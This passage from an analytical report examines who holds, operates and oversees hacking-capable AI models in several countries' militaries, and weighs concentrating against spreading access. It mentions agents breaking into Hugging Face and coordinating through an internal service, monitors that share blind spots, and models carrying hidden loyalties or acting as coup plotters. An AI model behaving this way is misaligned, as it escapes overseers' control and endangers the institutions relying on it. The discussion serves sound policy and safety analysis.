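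Russia's arrangements are less clear. In 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubikon, a centre that develops drone tactics, trains crews and sends its own teams to the front. That suggests tighter control from the top than in Ukraine, but ordinary Russian units also have drones, and outsiders don't know who approves most of their targets. Russia's military intelligence, domestic security and foreign intelligence agencies all have their own hackers, and Ukraine's intelligence and security services also conduct cyber operations, so these agencies are more obvious places for a hacking model than either country's drone force.

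### Australia

Australia's 2025 defence AI policy relies on named accountable officers. This addresses the question of who has to answer when an AI agent goes wrong, which American rules leave open.

Recording an officer's name on a form doesn't prove that the officer controlled what an AI agent did. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that present technical standards can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who was legally responsible or whether that person had the power to give permission. The paper proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified person. Software would check each action against the legal limits as it happened, and the responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority. The paper lists testing in practice among the open questions, so this is a proposed design rather than current Australian practice.

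The Australian Signals Directorate, which answers to the defence minister, conducts both signals intelligence and offensive cyber operations. An independent inspector-general can examine its work. The directorate's choice of suppliers may matter as much as its structure. Australia agreed in 2024 to pay Amazon at least A$2 billion for a top-secret cloud, so an accountable officer could end up answering for a model on machines that a foreign company built and helps to run. There is no public account of which frontier models the directorate uses.

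### The cases compared

This table combines documented arrangements with some inferences, which it marks as "presumably" or "probably".

| Country | Who has custody? | Who operates? | Who authorises? | Who checks? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Presumably the suppliers, for frontier models | AISI tests; the National Cyber Force attacks | Ministers, under intelligence law | A commissioner and a parliamentary committee | Good on institutions, thin on models |
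| China | Probably individual units, for open models | Cyberspace Force and other units | Presumably the Central Military Commission | Party and military inspectors | Purchasing notices; little on actual use |
| France | AMIAD, for models on Asgard | Cyber command for attacks; wider staff for other tools | President and chief of the defence staff, for cyber attacks | Parliament, mainly on plans and money | Good on AMIAD, thin on operations |
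| Israel | Intelligence units, partly on foreign clouds | Intelligence analysts | Officers and commanders | Military lawyers and parliament | Detailed but disputed |
| Ukraine | Front-line units, for drone software | Drone crews | Mostly unit commanders | Headquarters, partly through video | Good on drones, thin on hacking |
| Russia | Units and defence ministry centres, for drones | Drone crews | Unclear | Unclear | Thin |
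| Australia | Unclear | Signals Directorate, for cyber operations | Presumably the defence minister | Inspector-general | Good on law, thin on models |

Dependence on foreign suppliers best explains who has custody of the most capable models. Britain has skilled testers and an experienced cyber force, but it had to wait for the US government before testing could resume. France has spent heavily to avoid such dependence, and Chinese units can download a domestic model. Dependence also limits a country's choice of safeguards. A British unit that wants a version of Mythos with fewer refusals has to ask an American company, which may have to ask its own government.

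The threat a country faces better explains how far down the ranks AI has spread. Ukraine gave drone crews wide freedom because they were fighting a larger army and couldn't wait for a central office. Israel used Lavender on a large scale after the Hamas attack of October 2023. But threat doesn't explain who builds the systems. Israel relied heavily on an intelligence unit, while many of Ukraine's systems came from small companies working directly with soldiers.

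A country's size affects how many separate cyber organisations it can staff. Swinney cites American figures of about 61,000 military cyber personnel, of whom only 14,542 worked under Cyber Command, with the services keeping the rest. She doubts that a smaller country could staff both a central force and large teams in each service. That helps to explain why Britain's military and intelligence personnel share one force. Size explains little about France's arrangement, since France is similar in size to Britain but separates its organisations differently.

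Civilian control has more effect on who checks an AI system than on who holds it. Britain and Australia have independent officials who can examine secret work, and China has no known equivalent. But Israel and Ukraine also have elected governments, and both allowed AI to spread quickly during a war.

Seven countries are too few to fully separate these causes, and secrecy makes even the basic facts uncertain. Ukraine publicises its drones partly to attract money and support, so its arrangements may look more open and decentralised than they are. Britain explains its laws and reporting lines, but MacColl and colleagues found "an almost complete lack of primary evidence" about its cyber operations. If a small British team already had a copy of Mythos on a closed network, the answer on custody would be completely different, but the public record would not show it.

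## Is it safer to concentrate these systems or to spread them?

Britain has put its military and intelligence hackers into one joint force, while individual Chinese units can download a model and run it on their own premises. Neither government publishes enough about thefts and accidents to show which arrangement is safer. The choice therefore depends on arguments about security and power, some arithmetic, and research on how organisations have coped with other dangerous technologies.

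Spreading a capability can mean giving it to a few dozen trained cyber teams or putting it on a platform that the whole workforce uses. Many of the reasons for spreading it support only giving it to the trained teams.

### The case for a guarded unit

A small unit gives a spy fewer people to recruit and fewer buildings to break into. A government can also afford to protect it better, since keeping out the most capable foreign states would be expensive at one site and probably unaffordable at forty. But a small staff helps little if most of its members can copy most of the files, as was roughly the case in the CIA unit that lost the Vault 7 tools. A unit that holds the only copy of a system will also attract every foreign intelligence service that wants one.

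Specialists should also be better at spotting a model's mistakes, though the attacks of summer 2026 got past specialists at three organisations. A guarded unit would need people who can both break into a network and supervise a machine that does it quickly, which are different skills.

Responsibility should also be clearer with one holder than with forty who can blame one another. But concentrating a capability doesn't by itself make anyone responsible for it. The CIA kept its hacking tools in a single centre, yet no single person was accountable for the security of all the systems there.

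A single custodian can also withdraw a dangerous model faster. OpenAI struggled to find every copy of one research model on its own machines. If forty organisations held copies, each would have to do a similar search, and the recall would not be complete until the last one finished.

These are good reasons to keep the weights in very few places, but weaker reasons to limit who may send the model requests, because remote users do not get a copy of the weights.

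### The case for wider use

Attackers choose their targets, so the people who most need a model that finds flaws may be far from any guarded unit. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, arguing that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

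Papadatos is right that a model won't give a hospital the staff to install fixes. But slow defenders have the most to gain from an early start, so it mattered that CISA got Mythos Preview weeks after the NSA. A military base is somewhere between a software company and a hospital, because it has some technical staff but also old equipment that nobody can easily switch off for repairs.

People also learn to use a tool by using it. Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that adoption of a military innovation depends on its cost and on how much an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to change a great deal, so few built a serious carrier force. Suicide bombing was cheap, but it required armed groups to change how they recruited and planned,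 and some older groups, such as ETA in Spain, never adopted it. Horowitz expected organisations to adapt more easily if they were young, experimented a lot and did not define their main task too narrowly.

For a rich state, a commercial AI model costs little compared with a warship. By Horowitz's reasoning, the militaries that gain most from it will be those that can adapt their training and procedures to it, and units without access can't start adapting. This is probably the best argument for spreading access. Not every unit would need the strongest model, since operators could learn a good deal from a weaker one on a practice network. Horowitz's reasoning also suggests that a foreign military that steals the weights would need time to make full use of them, though a criminal gang with simpler aims would need less.

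Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, who used to lead the Marine Corps' cyber headquarters, said in April that she expected AI to strain the military's policy of "persistent engagement". Under that policy, the military constantly confronts hostile hackers as far from home as possible. Axios reported that the military had designed it for a small number of sophisticated adversaries. If AI gives many more groups the skill to attack, one expert unit may not have enough people to confront them all. Reynolds still wanted American forces "constantly" sparring abroad, but also learning to "fight hurt", which presumably means working after an attack has damaged their systems.

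Supporters of rapid adoption also say that rivals such as China will not wait. That is likely, but it mainly supports giving models quickly to people who would use them against those rivals, rather than giving an exploit-writing model to an American payroll office.

A single holder is also a single point of failure. A fire, a bad update or a political dispute can leave everyone without the capability at once. A poor judgement by the holder's leaders would affect everyone too, because no other organisation could test a different approach.

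### A calculation with invented numbers

Adding holders could raise the chance that at least one is seriously compromised. If each of n holders has a chance p of a serious compromise in a year, and their risks are independent, the chance that all of them get through the year safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one compromise is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose p is 1%. That figure is invented, because nobody has published a reliable estimate for model weights. The table also shows what happens if the holders share a weakness or differ in how careful they are.

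| Assumptions | Chance of at least one compromise in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 holder at 1% | 1% |
| 40 independent holders at 1% | About 33% |
| 150 independent holders at 1% | About 78% |
| 40 holders at about 1%, with half of that risk coming from one shared flaw | About 19% |
| 39 independent holders at 0.1% and one at 10% | About 13% |
| 10 independent holders at 1% | About 10% |
| 1 holder at 10% | 10% |

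A shared flaw seems to make forty holders safer, because some failures that would have happened separately now happen together. But when the flaw does cause a failure, all forty fail at once. A contractor that works for several holders could create such a flaw, as Irregular's tests for both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest.

Unequal security matters even more. If 39 careful holders and one careless holder have copies of the same model, the careless one causes most of the danger, so removing it would reduce the danger more than removing half of the careful ones. In the last two rows, one badly run guarded unit is about as dangerous as ten well-run ones combined. Moving every copy into one unit therefore reduces the risk only if that unit is at least reasonably secure.

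The calculation also assumes that p stays the same as n changes. A sole holder might face more determined attackers than any one of forty holders would, but it might also have more money to spend on security. Nobody has measured either effect.

Adding a second site can make the service much more dependable while roughly doubling the risk of theft. A thief needs to compromise only one site, because the stolen file can be copied again. If each site has a 1% chance of being compromised, a second site raises the risk of theft from 1% to about 2%. Losing access to the model requires both sites to be out of action at once. If two independent sites each have a 1% chance of being out of action for a whole year, the chance that both are is 0.01%.

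Project Glasswing started with about 40 organisations and grew to about 150. If one custodian keeps the weights and 150 organisations connect to them, n is 1 for theft of the weights and 150 for theft of a login, so Anthropic did not run a 78% risk of losing Mythos. A thief can do serious harm with a stolen login, but the custodian can cancel it, unlike a stolen copy of the weights.

### How long is exclusive custody worth having?

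Guarding a model prevents the most harm while nobody else has an equally good one. Fujimoto and Benz describe how American nuclear policy changed as such a lead disappeared. In the 1940s and 1950s, the United States tried to lock in its advantage over the Soviet Union. By the early 1960s it had lost much of that advantage, and the two countries moved towards mutual deterrence and later arms control. But the United States still had good reason to guard its bombs, because the Soviet arsenal did not give criminals access to a bomb. By contrast, anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight AI model.

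Estimates made in 2026 put open models well under a year behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, and the seven-month figure comes from simulated networks. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it had fewer of them. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

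Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar estimate. In October 2026, it found that GLM-5.3, the next version, scored as well on its index of cyber skill as the best closed models had six or seven months before. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found a lag of about four months for general ability. Hacking ability may be spreading a little more slowly than other skills, although the measurements used different tests and dates.

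A model that lags by a few months can still be much less capable if the leading models have just improved sharply. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it came out, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at writing exploits, according to The Decoder. It also did not refuse to help with offensive work.

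If the lag of six or seven months also applied to April's Mythos Preview, an open model would match it around October or November. But AISI cautioned that the lag may not hold for such a large jump. A government should cautiously assume it has only six months.

AISI describes the delay as preparation time, in which defenders with closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar help without the same safeguards. A government should therefore consider how a guarded unit uses that time. Defenders outside the unit benefit, even without access to the model, if the unit finds and reports flaws in widely used software. They will be no safer after six months if the unit has used the model only for its own operations.

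The delay also affects the calculation above. Forty independent holders with a 1% yearly risk have about an 18% chance of at least one theft in six months, compared with 33% in a year. The thief's lead also shrinks the later the theft happens, from the full lead in the first week to almost none in the last.

Some hacking skills are already cheap and widely available. Software makers often publish corrected code before the update reaches users, so an attacker can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Working from a fix is easier than finding a flaw from scratch, but an office that cannot test its own systems this way is at a disadvantage to anyone willing to spend $1,000 and the time needed for setup.

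Even when an open model matches the one a military unit uses, the unit may still have secrets worth guarding. It might have retrained its model on classified material or stored exploits and target lists with it, and a thief couldn't get these by downloading the open model.

### Accidents and the trouble with extra safeguards

Accidents are harder to put into a formula than theft. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents now and then however hard people try to prevent them. The parts of these systems interact in ways the operators don't expect, which Perrow called *interactive complexity*, and each event triggers the next too quickly for anyone to step in, which he called *tight coupling*.

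A fleet of hacking agents can have both unexpected interactions and tight links between its parts. The agents at OpenAI used its software-installation service as a message board, which nobody there had intended. A general platform is also tightly linked, since a bad update can reach more than a million users on the same day. Separate units with separate networks and slower updates would give people time to notice a failure in one place before it appeared everywhere.

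Perrow's theory also shows why neither arrangement is obviously right. Local operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when parts of a system interact unexpectedly, but tight coupling requires a central authority whose orders everyone follows at once. An organisation that faces both problems needs two incompatible styles of management. A headquarters that has to approve every step may miss what the operator can see, while forty teams that improvise may make one another's problems worse.

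Other researchers think Perrow was too pessimistic. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that constant training, backups and a habit of reporting errors kept dangerous work surprisingly safe. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because people tend to notice that a system was complex and tightly coupled only after it has failed.

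The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the records of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow. One of his cases is the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept a bomber flying nearby so that its crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the station if contact broke off. In January 1968 a bomber on this mission crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. If it had hit the radar, commanders would have lost contact with the station and the bomber together. That would have looked very much like a Soviet attack, so a precaution against false alarms could have caused one.

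In a 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards or backups can make a dangerous site less secure:

- one fault, or one traitor among the extra guards, can defeat several protections together;
- people take less care when they believe someone else is also watching;
- managers who feel safer take bigger risks.

All three apply to AI models. Each additional administrator with access to the weights is another person a foreign intelligence service can recruit. A commander may skim an agent's log because an automatic monitor has already checked it. The feeling of safety may have mattered in the laboratories' tests, which ran on networks that staff believed were isolated. Someone should confirm that a unit's network is closed before the unit removes a filter on that basis.

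Sagan did not conclude that organisations should abandon backups. A backup helps most when it fails for different reasons from the thing it protects. Two monitors built on the same AI model may miss the same behaviour, but a monitor and a block on outgoing traffic probably won't fail for the same reason.

### Power in a few hands

A guarded unit could protect a model from thieves, but its leaders could still misuse the model. Coup plotters normally need many others to take part, including soldiers to seize buildings and officials to keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse or warn someone. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, argued that advanced AI could remove this protection.

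They described three ways it might happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A developer could give a model a hidden loyalty that survives security tests. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at skills such as hacking, planning and persuasion. The third is most relevant to custody, because a guarded unit is meant to keep access exclusive. If an army depended on autonomous weapons, for example, a small group with a much better hacking model might disable or take over enough of them to prevent resistance.

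*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) makes a similar argument about the models that companies use internally before release. It names as possible plotters people with privileged access, people who gain access without permission, and the AI system itself. Governments know little about what these models can do or how their makers use them, which would let a plot move quickly and in secret. A classified military programme could leave Congress and the courts similarly uninformed.

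A coup might not be so easy. The political scientist Lindsay (2023), writing before the Forethought paper, observed that espionage and subversion within shared institutions tend to produce long, ambiguous contests rather than the quick victories people imagine for AI. He asked whether AI would make such methods more effective or only more complicated. Somebody who hacked a defence ministry would also still need judges, banks and tax offices to accept the new government.

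*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test. Anyone who predicts that concentrated access will lead to catastrophe has to explain how the influence it gives becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The Forethought argument meets this test fairly well for a future in which AI does most of a government's work, but less well for a hacking model in 2026, when people still staff the army and the ministries.

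A smaller abuse is easier to imagine. An official who wanted to read political opponents' messages once needed a team of hackers, linguists and analysts, any of whom might have complained to an inspector general. With a strong model, two or three people might be enough. The abuse would be illegal, but fewer people could report it.

General use would be a poor remedy for this danger because it would give every would-be plotter on the platform the same tools. The Forethought paper instead recommends sharing powerful systems among several organisations, auditing them for hidden loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. Governments could also design AI to follow the law rather than the person giving the orders. AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) discusses the drawbacks of that idea. One plausible drawback is that a model may misread the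 law and refuse a lawful order mid-operation. The judges who upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic were worried about this kind of failure.

Even oversight can become a way to gain power. A president who feared a coup could use that fear to justify putting allies in charge of every important AI system. It therefore matters whether the people who check a model can keep their jobs after they object.

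### Mixed designs

A government can give custody, operating access and release authority to different people. It can concentrate the parts that are hardest to recover after a theft and spread the rest, but each mixed design addresses only some of the objections.

*Central custody with remote access* avoids spreading copies of a system while still letting distant defenders use it. The weights stay at one site, and trained teams elsewhere send requests over a secure network. That site is still a single point of failure, so the government would need a second one, preferably with different staff and a different contractor. Remote access also works better in an office than on a ship whose communications an enemy is jamming. The ship could carry a weaker model, whose capture would do less harm.

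*Graded versions* of a system let people practise without access to all its capabilities. A base's network staff might have a version that finds flaws in their own systems and suggests fixes but does not write exploits. But defenders sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. They could then ask the specialist team for one, or run the stronger version only against a sealed copy of their own network.

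Graded versions depend heavily on central custody, because people who have a model's weights can often undo its refusals. A restricted version running on each base's own computers would therefore be a much weaker barrier than the same version running on the custodian's server.

A *separate tester* would address the objection that an agency should not judge the dangers of a model it wants. CAISI and AISI's joint work on Kimi K3 shows that bodies outside the military can test hacking ability. For a secret military version, the tester would need cleared staff and would have to test the model with its safeguards off, as operators would use it. This would give another group access to the model, and the test itself could go wrong, as AISI's July incident shows. The tester should therefore work on the custodian's machines where possible, rather than receive another copy.

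*Shared release authority* makes misuse harder for a few officials acting alone. Before an agent attacks a new target, an operator at Cyber Command might need approval from someone outside the command, and a record might go automatically to an inspector neither of them controls. This restores some of the human cooperation that AI removes. It also takes longer, and both approvers may become careless in the way Sagan described if each assumes the other has read the file. Giving them different questions would help. For example, one could judge whether the target is lawful and the other whether the agent can stay within it.

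A *planned widening of access* takes into account that an exclusive lead doesn't last long. A new hacking model could start in a guarded unit, go to trained defenders after tests, and reach other technical staff once open models can do the same things. The separate tester could determine when open models have caught up, so that the unit doesn't decide for itself how long to keep exclusive access. Access to the exploit-writing version could still be limited to trained cyber teams.
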